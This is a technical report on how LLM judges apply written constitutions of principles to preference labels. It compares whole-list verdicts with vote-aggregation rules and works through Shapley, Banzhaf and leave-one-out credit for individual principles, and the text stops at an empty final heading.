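If votes on separate principles explained the label a judge gives after reading the whole list, a drafter could study each principle by itself and combine the results. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, by Clifford, Amir and colleagues, provides the closest test of whether they do. In it, a discoverer model proposes principles, an annotator model votes on each pair under each principle, and an executor turns the constitution into final labels. The executor can be a judge that gives a single verdict or an aggregation rule that uses only the votes.

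Clifford and colleagues used three sets of human preferences: AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, which collects conversations on personal values and controversial topics. They ran the process with six models on each set, giving 18 settings. In each setting, they selected 30 principles one at a time so that a majority vote would match as many training labels as possible. They then compared five executors on held-out test pairs, first with principles from the original method and then with refined ones.

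Besides the judge and the majority vote, they tried a priority vote, which follows the most accurate applicable principle. They also trained a decision tree, which branches on the votes, and boosted trees, which sum the outputs of many small trees. *Democratic ICAI*, a follow-up that derives principles from debates between simulated personas, also applies them with language-model and decision-tree judges.

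| Executor | Accuracy, original principles | Accuracy, refined principles | Agreement with the judge, original | Agreement with the judge, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-verdict judge | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Boosted trees | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

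Accuracy here means agreement with the human labels. When both used the original principles, the judge and the majority vote chose the same response on 73.4% of the test pairs. Two methods with these accuracies and unrelated errors would agree on about 53%, so the votes predict much of what the judge does. The two still differed on more than a quarter of the pairs.

Some of this disagreement is probably noise. When the same model voted twice under the same principle and found it applicable both times, it chose the same response only 80.5% of the time, even at temperature 0, the least random setting. Without a similar figure for the judge's whole-list verdicts, it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement is noise.

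Clifford and colleagues attribute this to the judge supplying its own weighting. A plain list doesn't specify which principle takes precedence or what to do when none of them fits. The judge can fill these gaps, interpret vague wording and add criteria that the list omits, whereas an aggregation rule can only combine the votes.

The table gives this explanation some support. The boosted trees could learn from the training labels how to weight each vote, but with the original principles they were still about three points less accurate than the judge. The judge may therefore have used information missing from the votes. The majority and priority votes also agreed with each other on 83.4% of pairs, more than either agreed with the judge.

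But the gap has at least three other possible explanations that don't involve weighting. The first is that the original principles produced few votes. Averaged over the 18 settings, their coverage on the test pairs was about 17%, so a typical pair received about five votes from 30 principles. Coverage was also very uneven, and many principles applied to almost no pairs. The majority rule broke ties by choosing response A, so its labels for pairs with no votes or equal votes did not reflect the constitution.

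The annotator may also have had less information than the judge. The judge's published prompt template includes the user's request, but the annotator's contains only the two responses and the principles. A judge given the request can detect when a fluent response fails to answer it. Several refined principles also make exceptions when the user asks for brevity, which the annotator would have had to infer from the responses.

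The third reason is that selecting principles to suit the majority vote made it look better in training than it was. The majority vote's accuracy fell from 69.5% on the training pairs to 60.7% on the test pairs, while the judge's fell only from 66.4% to 64.5%. When Clifford and colleagues instead selected principles by correct minus incorrect votes, the judge led the majority vote by 1.4 points on test pairs, compared with 3.0 under the original selection. The uncertainty on these averages is around two points, so the difference is only suggestive.

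The decision tree's low scores are weak evidence about how the judge combines principles, because small trees represent vote counts poorly. A tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) endpoints to reproduce a majority vote over d principles exactly, when d is odd and every principle votes A or B. With 29 principles, that is 16,384 endpoints. Reproducing a priority vote takes only 2d + 1 endpoints, or 59, even with abstentions. Limits on a tree's size therefore push it towards rules in which one principle takes precedence over another. With the refined principles, the tree and the priority vote agreed on 95.5% of pairs.

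Clifford and colleagues trained the boosted trees to predict human labels, so the trees also don't show the most that votes could explain about the judge's labels. A researcher studying a constitution could fit the same kind of model to the judge's whole-list labels and test it on new pairs. If the model predicted nearly all of the new labels, up to the noise floor, separate votes would adequately summarise the judge's behaviour. If it didn't, the judge must be using something the votes don't capture. Even a good fit would not prove that each principle caused the labels its votes predicted.

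### Better principles, nearly the same accuracy

The refinement procedure tested each candidate principle on a sample of training pairs. It dropped candidates with very low coverage or with accuracy below 55% or 60%, depending on the setting. If candidates were only slightly above the accuracy limit, a model rewrote them using examples of correct and incorrect votes. The refined principles tended to be broader than original ones like "Select the response that includes more specific hashtags", and to contain exceptions, such as preferring specific details unless they are inaccurate.

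The principles improved by the usual measures. Across the 18 settings, average coverage on the test pairs rose from about 17% to about 50%, and average accuracy rose from about 60% to about 62%. A typical pair now received about 15 votes instead of five. Yet the single-verdict judge's accuracy rose by only one point, from 64.5% to 65.5%. Almost all of this gain came from AlpacaEval, the smallest of the three test sets, where the judge improved by about three points on average. Its accuracy barely changed on Chatbot Arena and fell slightly on PRISM.

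Clifford and colleagues conclude that once principles reach a basic standard, the coverage and accuracy of individual principles do not predict well how the whole constitution performs. An accurate principle may be redundant, and a broad one may be so vague that the judge has to work out what it means. Some principles help only under a particular aggregation rule, and selecting the highest-scoring principles can fill a constitution with near-duplicates. Constitutions with similar overall accuracy can also differ in content. On PRISM, constitutions derived by DeepSeek v3.1 Chat and GPT-4o-mini reached 65.7% and 66.0% accuracy, but the first emphasised personal relationships and narrative, while the second emphasised practical advice and inviting the user to elaborate.

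The majority vote improved much more than the judge, by 3.9 points. This fits the idea that the judge had already been compensating for weak principles. It could already choose a sensible response when the principles were narrow or didn't address the case, so there was less for the refinement to improve. The aggregation rule used only the votes, so better votes helped it directly.

After refinement, the judge and the majority vote were almost equally accurate, at 65.5% and 64.6%, but they still disagreed on 21.6% of pairs. Each pair had only two responses, so one was right and the other wrong whenever they disagreed, and each must have been right on roughly half of those pairs. The two would be nearly interchangeable for a developer who cares only about average agreement with people, but not for a drafter who wants to know what a principle does to particular labels.

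The invented example shows that a principle's effect can depend on the executor. Suppose H and S, each judged alone, produce identical labels on all 100 pairs. A majority vote of H, S and C would then always follow H and S, so the cautious response would win 70 times with or without C. When the judge reads all three together, it picks the cautious response 64 times, and removing C raises this to 72. C's effect is therefore zero under the majority vote and −8 under the single-verdict judge, although its isolated labels are the same in both cases.

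### Reading criteria singly or together

Findeis et al. and Clifford et al. both asked for votes on several principles in one call, so other principles could have influenced each vote. Two studies measured this influence in judges that check outputs against a rubric, or list of criteria. In both, the judge gave a separate verdict on each criterion, whether it saw one or many. The results therefore show how other criteria affect a verdict, but not how a judge combines criteria into a single preference label. The judges also assessed one output at a time instead of comparing two.

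In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 2,458 yes-or-no criteria with human labels. Some criteria applied to research reports, which averaged about 7,100 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and others to records of coding agents at work, which averaged about 49,400 tokens. Six models judged a fixed fifth of the benchmark, first with one criterion per call and then in batches.

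For the research reports, batching caused small changes in both directions. For the coding records, all six models became less accurate once a call contained four or five criteria, often by ten points or more. The sample had only about 170 coding checks, so each model's exact loss is uncertain, but all six are unlikely to have fallen by chance. Peng and colleagues suggest that the judge had to search a long record for several things at once, with the evidence for each criterion scattered throughout. Most pairs of chatbot responses are much shorter, so the research reports are probably the better guide to ordinary preference labelling. The coding result is a reason to use separate calls when the responses are long.

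A judge can add standards of its own even when each principle gets a separate call. Peng and colleagues inspected errors made by leading models. In some, the model had imposed conditions absent from the criterion, such as particular wording. In others, it had accepted partial evidence as meeting the whole requirement. A vote on a single principle therefore reflects the judge's interpretation of that principle, which may change when other principles are present.

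In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch compared judging one criterion at a time with judging the whole rubric at once on shorter texts. Three inexpensive judges gave verdicts on 5,003 output-criterion pairs, covering essays, chatbot replies, dialogues and answers to questions. The judges saw single criteria first and each output's whole rubric later. Rao and Callison-Burch used a rerun of about a tenth of the outputs to allow for noise.

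| Judge | Verdicts that differed between the two approaches | Verdicts that changed when whole-rubric calls were repeated | Extra change between approaches, on the repeated outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.3% | 13.8% | 9.5 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.6% | 12.1% | 10.3 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.6% | 7.4% | 3.5 points |

Seeing the other criteria appears to have changed about one verdict in ten for two of the judges and about one in thirty for Gemini, after allowing for noise. But the main runs were eight days apart and the model names didn't specify fixed versions, so an unannounced update could account for part of the difference.

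With the whole rubric, overall accuracy was only 1.5 points higher for Luna, 1.4 for Gemini and 0.3 for DeepSeek. Many verdicts changed, but the new ones were right about as often as the old ones. Accuracy changed more on some datasets. On essays by English learners, which the judges graded on ordered levels, Luna and Gemini each gained about six points from seeing the whole rubric. Luna lost 5.3 points on long answers to questions, and Gemini lost 4.5 on assistant replies.

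The form of the answer also seems to matter. Luna changed 39% of its essay grades between the two approaches but only about 12% of its verdicts on the two datasets with yes-or-no criteria. DeepSeek and Gemini showed the same pattern. A vote of A, B or "not applicable" is more like a yes-or-no verdict than a grade, so the lower figures are probably more relevant to a constitution.

Judging one criterion at a time took 4.9 times as many requests as judging whole rubrics, but it cost only 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute the smaller increase in cost mainly to the judges' generated text, which made up most of the cost and had to be produced for every criterion under either approach. If the costs of pairwise votes follow the same pattern, a researcher can afford a separate call for each principle, and each call should include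 the user's request.

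## The Shapley value of a principle in the judge's prompt

Isolation tests H with no other principles in the prompt, and leave-one-out tests it with all the others, but neither tests it with only some of them. The Shapley value averages H's effect over all these cases. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953, in a paper on games whose players can form coalitions. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described a player's value as the "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". In a constitution, the players are the principles and a coalition is any subset of them.

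### Averaging over orders

Suppose a researcher starts with no principles, adds them one at a time and records how much the payoff changes at each step. Three principles can be added in six orders.

| Order of adding | Change from H | Change from S | Change from C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H, S, C | +30 | +2 | −8 | +24 |
| H, C, S | +30 | +4 | −10 | +24 |
| S, H, C | +2 | +30 | −8 | +24 |
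| S, C, H | +4 | +30 | −10 | +24 |
| C, H, S | +30 | +4 | −10 | +24 |
| C, S, H | +4 | +30 | −10 | +24 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +16.67 | +16.67 | −9.33 | +24 |

In the first row, H takes the payoff from 40 to 70, S takes it to 72, and C brings it down to 64.

H comes first in two of the six orders, where it adds its isolation effect, +30 points. It comes last in two others, where it adds its leave-one-out effect, +4. In the remaining two it comes second, adding 2 points after S and 30 after C, and neither simpler method measures these changes. With n principles, each principle takes each position in 1/n of the orders, so for a constitution of twenty, the isolation and leave-one-out effects each get only 5% of the weight in the average.

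*TracLLM* (2025) traces a model's output to passages in a long input. A proof in the paper uses two cases to show why it matters what a passage contributes both when it is added first and when it is added last. If any one of several passages is enough to produce the output, a passage contributes only when it is added before the others, so leave-one-out scores them all at zero. If the output requires all the passages, a passage contributes only when it is added after the others, so isolation scores them all at zero. The Shapley value is positive in both cases.

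Listing every order soon becomes impractical, but the same average can be written as a sum over subsets. Let T be any subset that leaves out principle j (S already names a principle in the example), and let |T| be the number of principles in it. The Shapley value of j is

φ(j) = sum over all T of [ |T|! × (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T and j) − v(T) ]

The first bracket is the share of orders in which the principles in T, and no others, come before j. For H, this share is 1/3 when T is empty, 1/6 when T is S alone or C alone, and 1/3 when T contains both. The weighted sum is 30/3 + 2/6 + 30/6 + 4/3, or 16.67.

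### The four axioms

Shapley derived the formula from a short list of conditions, or axioms, and proved that no other formula meets them all. The usual modern list has four axioms, which apply directly to the principles in a judge's prompt.

- Efficiency: the principles' values add up to the payoff with the whole constitution minus the payoff with none, which is 64 − 40 = 24 here.
- Symmetry: two principles get the same value if swapping one for the other never changes the payoff, as with H and S.
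- Null player: a principle that doesn't change the payoff of any subset gets zero.
- Additivity: if one payoff is the sum of two others, a principle's value under it is the sum of its values under those two.

Shapley's original list had only three axioms. In the version given in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, the efficiency axiom applies to any group of players that determines the payoff by itself, and it assigns the whole payoff to that group. The null player condition follows from this. If a principle never changes the payoff, the other principles determine it by themselves, so their values must sum to the full payoff. The values of all the principles in the constitution must sum to the same amount, so the extra principle's value is zero.

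Leave-one-out fails efficiency. Its scores add up to too little in the invented example, but they can also add up to too much. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) gives a case where two parts of a prompt have no effect separately but together raise the payoff from 0 to 1. Removing either part lowers the payoff back to 0, so leave-one-out gives each part a score of 1, and the scores add up to 2 when the total gain is only 1.

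Naudot and colleagues set additivity aside because they never combined payoffs, but a study of a constitution does, because its payoff is an average over response pairs. Additivity means a principle's value for the whole dataset is the average of its values on the individual pairs. A researcher can therefore calculate the values pair by pair, then average them separately for medical or coding questions without running the judge again.

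Without additivity, the other three axioms (efficiency, symmetry and the null player condition) allow more than one formula. For example, dividing the 24 points equally among all the principles that ever change the payoff satisfies those three axioms but violates additivity. This rule gives C a score of +8, even though C lowers the payoff of every subset it joins.

Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that the researcher needs to apply the axioms only to the actual table of payoffs, the smaller tables for its subsets, and the sums and differences of these. The standard proof applies them to every possible table, and most of those have nothing to do with the constitution under study.

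### The judge's own preference as the starting point

In Shapley's original theory, an empty coalition has a payoff of zero, but the judge in the example scores 40 with no principles in its prompt. Naudot and colleagues allow for such a baseline by measuring efficiency relative to the model's output on an empty prompt.

The wording of the no-principle prompt therefore affects every Shapley value. One of the judge prompts that Findeis and colleagues published instructs the judge to follow the rules if they apply and otherwise to choose at random. With no rules, a judge following this prompt would pick the cautious response on about 50 pairs, instead of the 40 in the example. If the other seven payoffs stayed the same, the Shapley values would sum to 14 instead of 24, and each would fall by 3.33. C's value would go from −9.33 to −12.67 although nothing about C had changed. Leave-one-out scores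 would stay the same, since they don't use the no-principle prompt.

Shapley values are safer to report in points than as percentages of the total, because negative values make the percentages hard to read. H and S would each have 69% of the 24 points, and C would have −39%. If the principles' positive and negative effects nearly cancelled, the total would be close to zero and the percentages could reach the thousands.

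### The Banzhaf value

There is more than one way to form a coalition at random. For the Shapley value, we first draw the number of other principles, with every number from 0 to n − 1 equally likely, and then draw a random subset of that size. For the Banzhaf value, we flip a fair coin for each of the other principles to decide whether to include it in the prompt, so every subset is equally likely. The Banzhaf value is named after John Banzhaf, who wrote about weighted voting in a law review in 1965.

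Adding H to each of the four subsets changes the result by 30, 2, 30 and 4, so its Banzhaf value is the plain average, 16.5. S also gets 16.5, and C gets −9.5. These add up to 23.5 instead of 24, because the Banzhaf value doesn't satisfy efficiency. Half a point matters little here, but the gap can be much larger in other tables, and a researcher who needs the scores to add up to the whole change should use the Shapley value.

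The Banzhaf value of H is the average payoff with H in the prompt minus the average payoff without it. The four payoffs with H average 66.5 and the four without it average 50, so the value is 16.5. An ordinary linear regression fitted to all eight payoffs would give H a coefficient of 16.5 as well.

In *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026) ran every version of a prompt that ended with "3+2=". The prompt began with one of seven instructions or none, followed by ten places that each held a worked example or nothing, giving 8,192 versions. The payoff was the probability that the model's next token was "5", divided by that probability when the model saw the sum alone. The Shapley values of the instructions and examples correlated with their regression coefficients at 0.969 for Mistral-7B and 0.997 for GPT-OSS-20B.

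Since the experiment covered every combination, those coefficients are Banzhaf-style averages, and the high correlations suggest that the choice between the two weightings made little difference. But a correlation ignores differences in scale, and the paper's printed formula multiplies by the number of subsets of each size, where Shapley's divides by it. This may be only a misprint, but if the calculation followed the printed formula, the correlations are not evidence about Shapley's weights.

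### Running every subset of a four-part prompt

When a prompt has only a few parts, a researcher can run every subset and needs no sampling. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, did this to study anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull a later estimate towards it. The prompts had four fields:

1. a scene, such as a spinner stopping at a number;
2. the number itself;
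3. a question about whether some percentage is higher or lower than that number;
4. a request for a best guess.

For each of the 16 subsets of four prompt fields, Valencia-Clavijo recorded the log-probability that a model gave to every answer from 0% to 100%, replacing missing fields with empty text. One of the fields was a number. Its Banzhaf value for an answer is its average effect on that answer's log-probability over the eight combinations of the other three fields. Valencia-Clavijo tested six small open models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, once with a low number and once with a number 55 points higher.

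The higher number usually raised the model's expected answer. Its Banzhaf value, averaged over the 101 answers, often rose too, but for GPT-Neo-125M it frequently fell while the expected answer rose. Valencia-Clavijo concluded that the two measures capture different aspects of a model's sensitivity. A simpler explanation is that the payoff weights all 101 answers equally, so the changes can cancel out when a number makes high answers more likely and low ones less likely. For a pairwise judge, a researcher can avoid this by using the log-probability of the more cautious response minus that of the other as the payoff.

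The experiment is a useful precedent for a short constitution. Four principles would need 16 prompts, or 32 calls per pair with both response orders, and if the model reveals its probabilities, they give a finer payoff than a count of labels. Principles are also easier to remove than Valencia-Clavijo's fields. The number appeared twice in the template, so removing it left a question with nothing to compare the percentage to. A principle is usually a complete sentence, and the prompt still makes sense without it. However, the number of subsets doubles with each added principle, so full enumeration is practical only for short lists.

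### Order and unlikely constitutions

The formula assumes that v(T) depends only on which principles are in T. A prompt also lists them in some order, and order alone can change a judge's verdicts, so the researcher needs a rule for turning each subset into text.

The simplest rule keeps the included principles in their published order, with no gaps where others are left out. The orders in the table above are then used only to calculate the average, and C always comes last in the prompt, even in the rows where it is added first. Lauziere and colleagues and Valencia-Clavijo both kept the parts of the prompt in fixed places. Under this rule, the values add up to the effect of the constitution as published, but a principle's score includes any advantage it gets from its place in the list.

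Another rule averages each payoff over several shuffled orders, as with leave-one-out. A researcher could also add each new principle at the end of the prompt, so that the judge reads the principles in the order they were added. With either of these rules, the scores add up to the average effect of the constitution over shuffled orders. This average could differ from 24 if the published order matters to the judge.

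Some subsets are also constitutions that nobody would use. The Shapley value gives every subset size the same total weight, so with twenty principles, a quarter of the weight falls on prompts with at most four other principles. A judge with so few instructions may rely much more on its own preferences than it would with the full list. The Banzhaf value gives these short prompts only about 1% of the weight, but it puts 83% on prompts with 7 to 12 other principles, which are about half the length of the real constitution. The comparison a drafter would recognise, between the full list and the list without the principle, has a weight of 1 in 20 in the Shapley value and 1 in 524,288 in the Banzhaf value.

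Other subsets may be hard to interpret whatever their length. If one principle tells the judge to prefer detailed answers and another makes an exception for users who ask for brevity, half of all subsets contain only one of the two. The researcher can treat the pair as a single principle or leave out the subsets that make no sense. Lauziere and colleagues had to leave out some subsets because two of their instructions could never appear together, and they adjusted the weights accordingly. Shapley's proof doesn't cover the adjusted weights, so the researcher has to justify them separately.

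### No study of a whole constitution

A search of preprints in October 2026 found no study that calculates Shapley or Banzhaf values for the principles in a constitution when the judge reads the whole constitution and gives a single verdict. The search used only a few combinations of terms, so it may have missed work that describes the idea differently.

Several studies come close to calculating the Shapley value of a principle in a judge's prompt. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford and colleagues gave a judge whole constitutions but scored individual principles by coverage and accuracy. Asgari and colleagues calculated exact Shapley values for checklist items, but their judge answers each item separately, so they could work out the verdict for any shorter checklist from stored answers. *MaxShapley* (2025) uses a language model's score as the payoff and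 divides it among the information sources behind a generated answer. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) uses a Shapley-style calculation to show which output words each adjustable attribute of a prompt affects, but it involves no judge.

The missing experiment is mathematically possible, and with three or four principles it would take little more computation than the leave-one-out and isolation tests together. Until someone runs it, there is no evidence on how much the Shapley values of real principles differ from the scores from those two tests.

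### Choosing between the Shapley value and leave-one-out

The four scores answer different questions.

| Question | Score to use | H | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would deleting only this principle cost? | Leave-one-out | +4 | −8 |
| What does the principle do by itself? | Isolation | +30 | −10 |
| How much of the constitution's total effect should this principle get? | Shapley | +16.67 | −9.33 |
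| What does it add on average if each other principle is equally likely to be in or out? | Banzhaf | +16.5 | −9.5 |

The argument for the Shapley value is strongest when people want to divide credit for a joint result. If each principle were credited with the change it made when the drafters added it, the first of H and S to be added would get 30 points and the second would get 2. Two groups of citizens who had proposed nearly the same rule would then get very different scores just because one rule was added before the other. Averaging over all orders removes this effect. The average can also help early in drafting, when nobody knows which of the other principles will be kept.

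The Shapley value is a poor guide to the effect of deleting a single principle. A drafter who read H's 16.67 as the effect of deleting H would expect the payoff to fall from 64 to about 47, but it would fall only to 60. H adds either about 30 points or almost nothing, depending on whether S is present, and it adds close to 16.67 to no subset in the table. C's effect hardly varies, so its Shapley value and leave-one-out effect lead to much the same prediction.

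Asgari and colleagues made a similar distinction in practice. They calculated Shapley credit for every check, but their rule allows a check to be deleted, however much credit it has, if other checks catch all the flawed outputs it catches. This is a leave-one-out test on the labelled examples.

Leave-one-out is also not a reliable substitute for the Shapley value. Naudot and colleagues compared the two on prompts that listed four to ten symptoms and asked GPT-4.1-mini for a likely disease. The similarity between the two sets of scores fluctuated noticeably with the number of symptoms. They tested only one model on one task, and their payoff measured how closely each answer resembled the answer to the full prompt, so the size of the fluctuation may be different for a judge.

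A researcher who has run every subset can calculate all four scores from the same labels. The separate effects behind each average, such as the 30, 30, 2 and 4 behind H's 16.67, are also worth publishing.

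## Exact credit when each principle is answered separately

With twenty principles, 100 pairs and both response orders, a single-verdict judge would need about 210 million calls to label the pairs under every subset of principles. A per-principle judge answers each principle separately, and a fixed aggregation rule combines the answers. The researcher can then compute the verdict for any subset by applying the rule to the stored answers for its principles, so the judge needs to label the pairs only once. With one call per principle, this takes 4,000 calls.

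For some rules, exact credit can also be computed without enumerating the million subsets. Asgari and colleagues proved this for all-must-pass checklists, where an output passes only if the judge answers Yes to every check. Their judge graded single outputs, such as security reports and summaries, so the result needs some adapting before it applies to preference labels.

### Equal shares among the failed checks

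Take one output, and let F be the set of checks to which the judge answered No. The payoff v(T) is 1 if a checklist containing only the checks in T would fail the output, and 0 if it would pass it. One No is enough to fail an output, so v(T) is 1 whenever T contains at least one member of F. The Shapley value of check j is then

φ(j) = 1/|F| if j is in F, and 0 if it is not

A check outside F has a Yes, so adding it never changes the verdict, and its credit is zero by the null player axiom. If all the checks are added in a random order, the verdict changes exactly once, from pass to fail, when the first member of F is added. Each member of F is equally likely to be first, so check j in F causes the change in 1/|F| of the orders, and this fraction is its credit. These shares add up to 1, the payoff of the full checklist, as efficiency requires. If F is empty, the output passes and every check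 gets zero.

The Banzhaf value of a failed check j is the probability that a random subset contains none of the other failed checks, since only then does j change the verdict. This probability is 1/2^(|F|−1). With three failed checks, each gets 1/4 and the total is 0.75 instead of 1.

### Catch credit, blame and unique catches

A checklist can fail an output that deserves to fail or one that doesn't. To separate the two cases, Asgari and colleagues use one pass-or-fail label per output, and they define three quantities for each check:

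- Catch credit is the sum of the check's shares over the flawed outputs.
- False-fail blame is the sum of its shares over the correct outputs.
- A unique catch is a flawed output that only this check fails.

Credit summed over all checks equals the number of flawed outputs caught, and blame summed over all checks equals the number of correct outputs that were marked as failing. For n outputs and k checks, all three quantities can be computed in one pass over the n × k table of answers.

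The paper illustrates them with four checks and five outputs.

| Output | Label | Failed checks | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | flawed | A | A: 1 |
| R2 | flawed | A, B | A and B: 1/2 each |
| R3 | flawed | B, C, D | B, C and D: 1/3 each |
| R4 | correct | D | D: 1 |
| R5 | correct | none | none |

On the three flawed outputs, the credit can be compared with two simpler scores.

| Score on the flawed outputs | A | B | C | D | Sum |
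|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw fail count | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley (catch credit) | 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 3 |

A check's raw fail count equals its isolation effect, because a checklist with only that check fails the same outputs as the check itself, and an empty checklist fails none. Its leave-one-out effect is the number of flawed outputs that it alone catches. There are three flawed outputs, but the raw counts add up to six and the leave-one-out effects add up to one. A and B have the same raw count, but A gets more credit because it caught R1 alone and shared R2 with only one other check.

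D also has a blame of 1, because it is the only check that fails the correct output R4. Deleting D would let R4 pass without losing a catch, since B and C would still fail R3. Deleting B or C alone would change no verdict.

One of Asgari and colleagues' test cases shows why credit and blame need to be read together. It has nine reports on the security of a cloud storage account, three correct and six flawed. Six hand-written checks caught five of the flawed reports and passed all the correct ones. The check against claiming exposures that don't exist received 2.25 of the 5 credits and was the only one to catch two of the reports. After a language model revised the checklist four times, the checklist had nine checks and failed every report. Three of those checks failed all nine reports. Ranking by catch credit alone would put these three first, at 1.39 each, even though they were the only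 checks with any blame, at 1 each.

Leave-one-out would also have missed the problem, because if a drafter deleted one of the three, the other two would still fail every correct report.

The same totals can describe a large set of checks. Across twelve test environments, the 72 hand-written checks had a total credit of 60 and a total blame of 1, so they caught 60 of 72 flawed reports and failed one of 36 correct ones. The 92 checks in a model-written draft had a total blame of 34 on the same 36 correct reports. A check with a score of zero is harder to interpret, because it may guard against a flaw that none of the labelled outputs contains.

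### Majority votes on preference labels

A judge comparing two responses has to prefer one of them, so a majority vote, which Clifford and colleagues used, suits preference labels better than an all-must-pass rule. The derivation that follows is this report's own.

Suppose each principle votes for response A, votes for response B or doesn't apply. The payoff of a subset of principles is +1 if A has more votes, −1 if B has more, and 0 if the votes are tied or the subset is empty. A principle that doesn't apply never changes the result, so its value is zero. Principles that vote the same way are interchangeable, so by symmetry they have equal values. For each pair of responses, we therefore only need to find the value of a vote for A and the value of a vote for B.

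A vote for A changes the result only when it breaks a tie or, if B is ahead by one vote, creates one. Either change raises the payoff by 1. The value of a vote for A is therefore the probability that, in a random order, the votes before it are tied or have B ahead by one.

With two votes for A and one for B, this works out as follows for either of the A votes:

1. It comes first in a third of the orders. The count is tied at zero, so the vote adds 1.
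2. It comes second in a third of them. Half the time it follows the B vote and adds 1. Otherwise it follows the other A vote and adds nothing.
3. It comes last in a third of them. The other two votes cancel out, so it adds 1.

Each vote for A adds an average of (1 + 1/2 + 1)/3, or 5/6. The vote for B subtracts 1 when it comes first or second and nothing when it comes last, so its value is −2/3. The three values, 5/6, 5/6 and −2/3, add up to 1, the payoff for a win by A.

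For any number of votes, let a be the number for A, b the number for B, and m their sum. The value of one vote for A is

φ = (1/m) × sum over s = 0 to m − 1 of [ C(a − 1, s/2 rounded down) × C(b, s/2 rounded up) / C(m − 1, s) ]

Here s is the number of earlier votes, and C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y items from x, which is zero if y is larger than x. A vote for B gets the negative of the same formula with a and b swapped. The values depend only on the two counts, so a researcher can calculate them once for each possible split and then look them up.

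Clifford and colleagues' original principles produced about five votes on a typical pair. The possible splits of five votes give these values:

| Split | Each vote on the winning side | Each vote on the losing side |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | +0.20 | – |
| 4 to 1 | +0.35 | −0.40 |
| 3 to 2 | +0.73 | −0.60 |

Signs are relative to the winning response. Credit for a unanimous vote is divided equally, as it is for a failed output under all-must-pass. Votes count for more when the result is close. Leave-one-out is more extreme. It gives every vote 0 in the first two rows, and in the third it gives 1 to each winning vote and 0 to each losing vote. By contrast, a score that subtracts incorrect votes from correct ones weighs every vote equally, however lopsided the result.

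To average the values over a whole dataset, a researcher can set the payoff to +1 when the majority picks the response a human preferred. A principle's average value then measures how much it helps the vote agree with people. Positive contributions roughly correspond to catch credit, and negative ones to false-fail blame.

The values also depend on how ties are broken. If ties go to response A, as they did in Clifford and colleagues' study, an empty list of principles already gives A. A 2-to-1 vote for A then leaves the result unchanged, so the values must sum to zero. They become 1/3, 1/3 and −2/3. Each principle that voted for A loses more than half its value, although no votes have changed.

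### Whether an answer depends on the other checks

The formulas are exact for the stored answers, but they predict what would happen with a shorter list only if the judge would give the same answers when it read that list. Asgari and colleagues tested this by putting the same check in shorter and longer checklists. Between 2.1% and 3.5% of the answers changed, compared with 0% to 3.2% when they reran the same checklist. They describe the changes as within the range of the reruns, but 3.5% is slightly above it, so the other checks may have a small effect, though a large one is unlikely.

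The test used only Claude models as judges, and its shortest lists had two to four checks, so no check was ever judged alone. Other evidence suggests that adding a second criterion to the prompt may affect scores more than adding any later one. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* compared scores for criteria judged alone with scores for the same criteria judged together. When Qwen3-32B scored answers to research questions from 0 to 4, the average difference was 0.20 points with two criteria in the prompt and 0.36 with eight.

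The same paper tested yes-or-no criteria for medical conversations, up to ten per prompt. Judging them together changed 11% of the verdicts for Qwen3-32B and 27% for Llama-3.1-8B, while reruns changed at most 2%. Both models are older and smaller than the Claude judges. But the newer judges in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* were also affected, so we can't assume that Asgari and colleagues' result holds for other judges.

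Even if only 3% of answers change, independently of each other, about 26% of outputs will have at least one changed answer on a ten-item checklist. Many of those outputs will keep their verdict, because an output that fails three checks still fails if one answer changes to Yes. When Asgari and colleagues regraded several edited checklists from scratch, the pass and catch rates were within 4.2 points of those they had calculated from stored answers.

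A researcher can avoid the problem by judging each principle in a separate call. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, does this with 15 criteria per task. Its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, sees only the output and one criterion in each call. If the judge answers differently on the same criterion when the full list is short than when it is long, the difference must therefore be noise.

Even when each principle gets its own call, a judge that likes one response overall may vote for it under every principle. This is a form of the halo effect known from human ratings. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites this effect as a reason to judge criteria one at a time, but doing so may not eliminate it. If the judge's overall impression makes the votes nearly unanimous, the formula will give almost the same score to every principle that applies, even if some are more useful than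 others.

Some evidence on this comes from *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025), which studied comparisons of responses to questions about images. Human annotators compared each pair on one criterion at a time, and the researchers mostly kept pairs on which different criteria favoured different responses. Judges received one criterion per call, with an instruction to ignore everything else. At best, a judge matched the human choice on every criterion for 32.78% of open-ended prompts and 53.17% of reasoning prompts. This measure is strict: a judge that was right on 70% of its votes would match all of them on only about 30% of prompts with three or four criteria. The pairs were also chosen to be difficult, and stronger judges have come out since. Still, a researcher should check how often the votes under different principles disagree before dividing credit among those principles.

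### The rule's verdict and the judge's verdict

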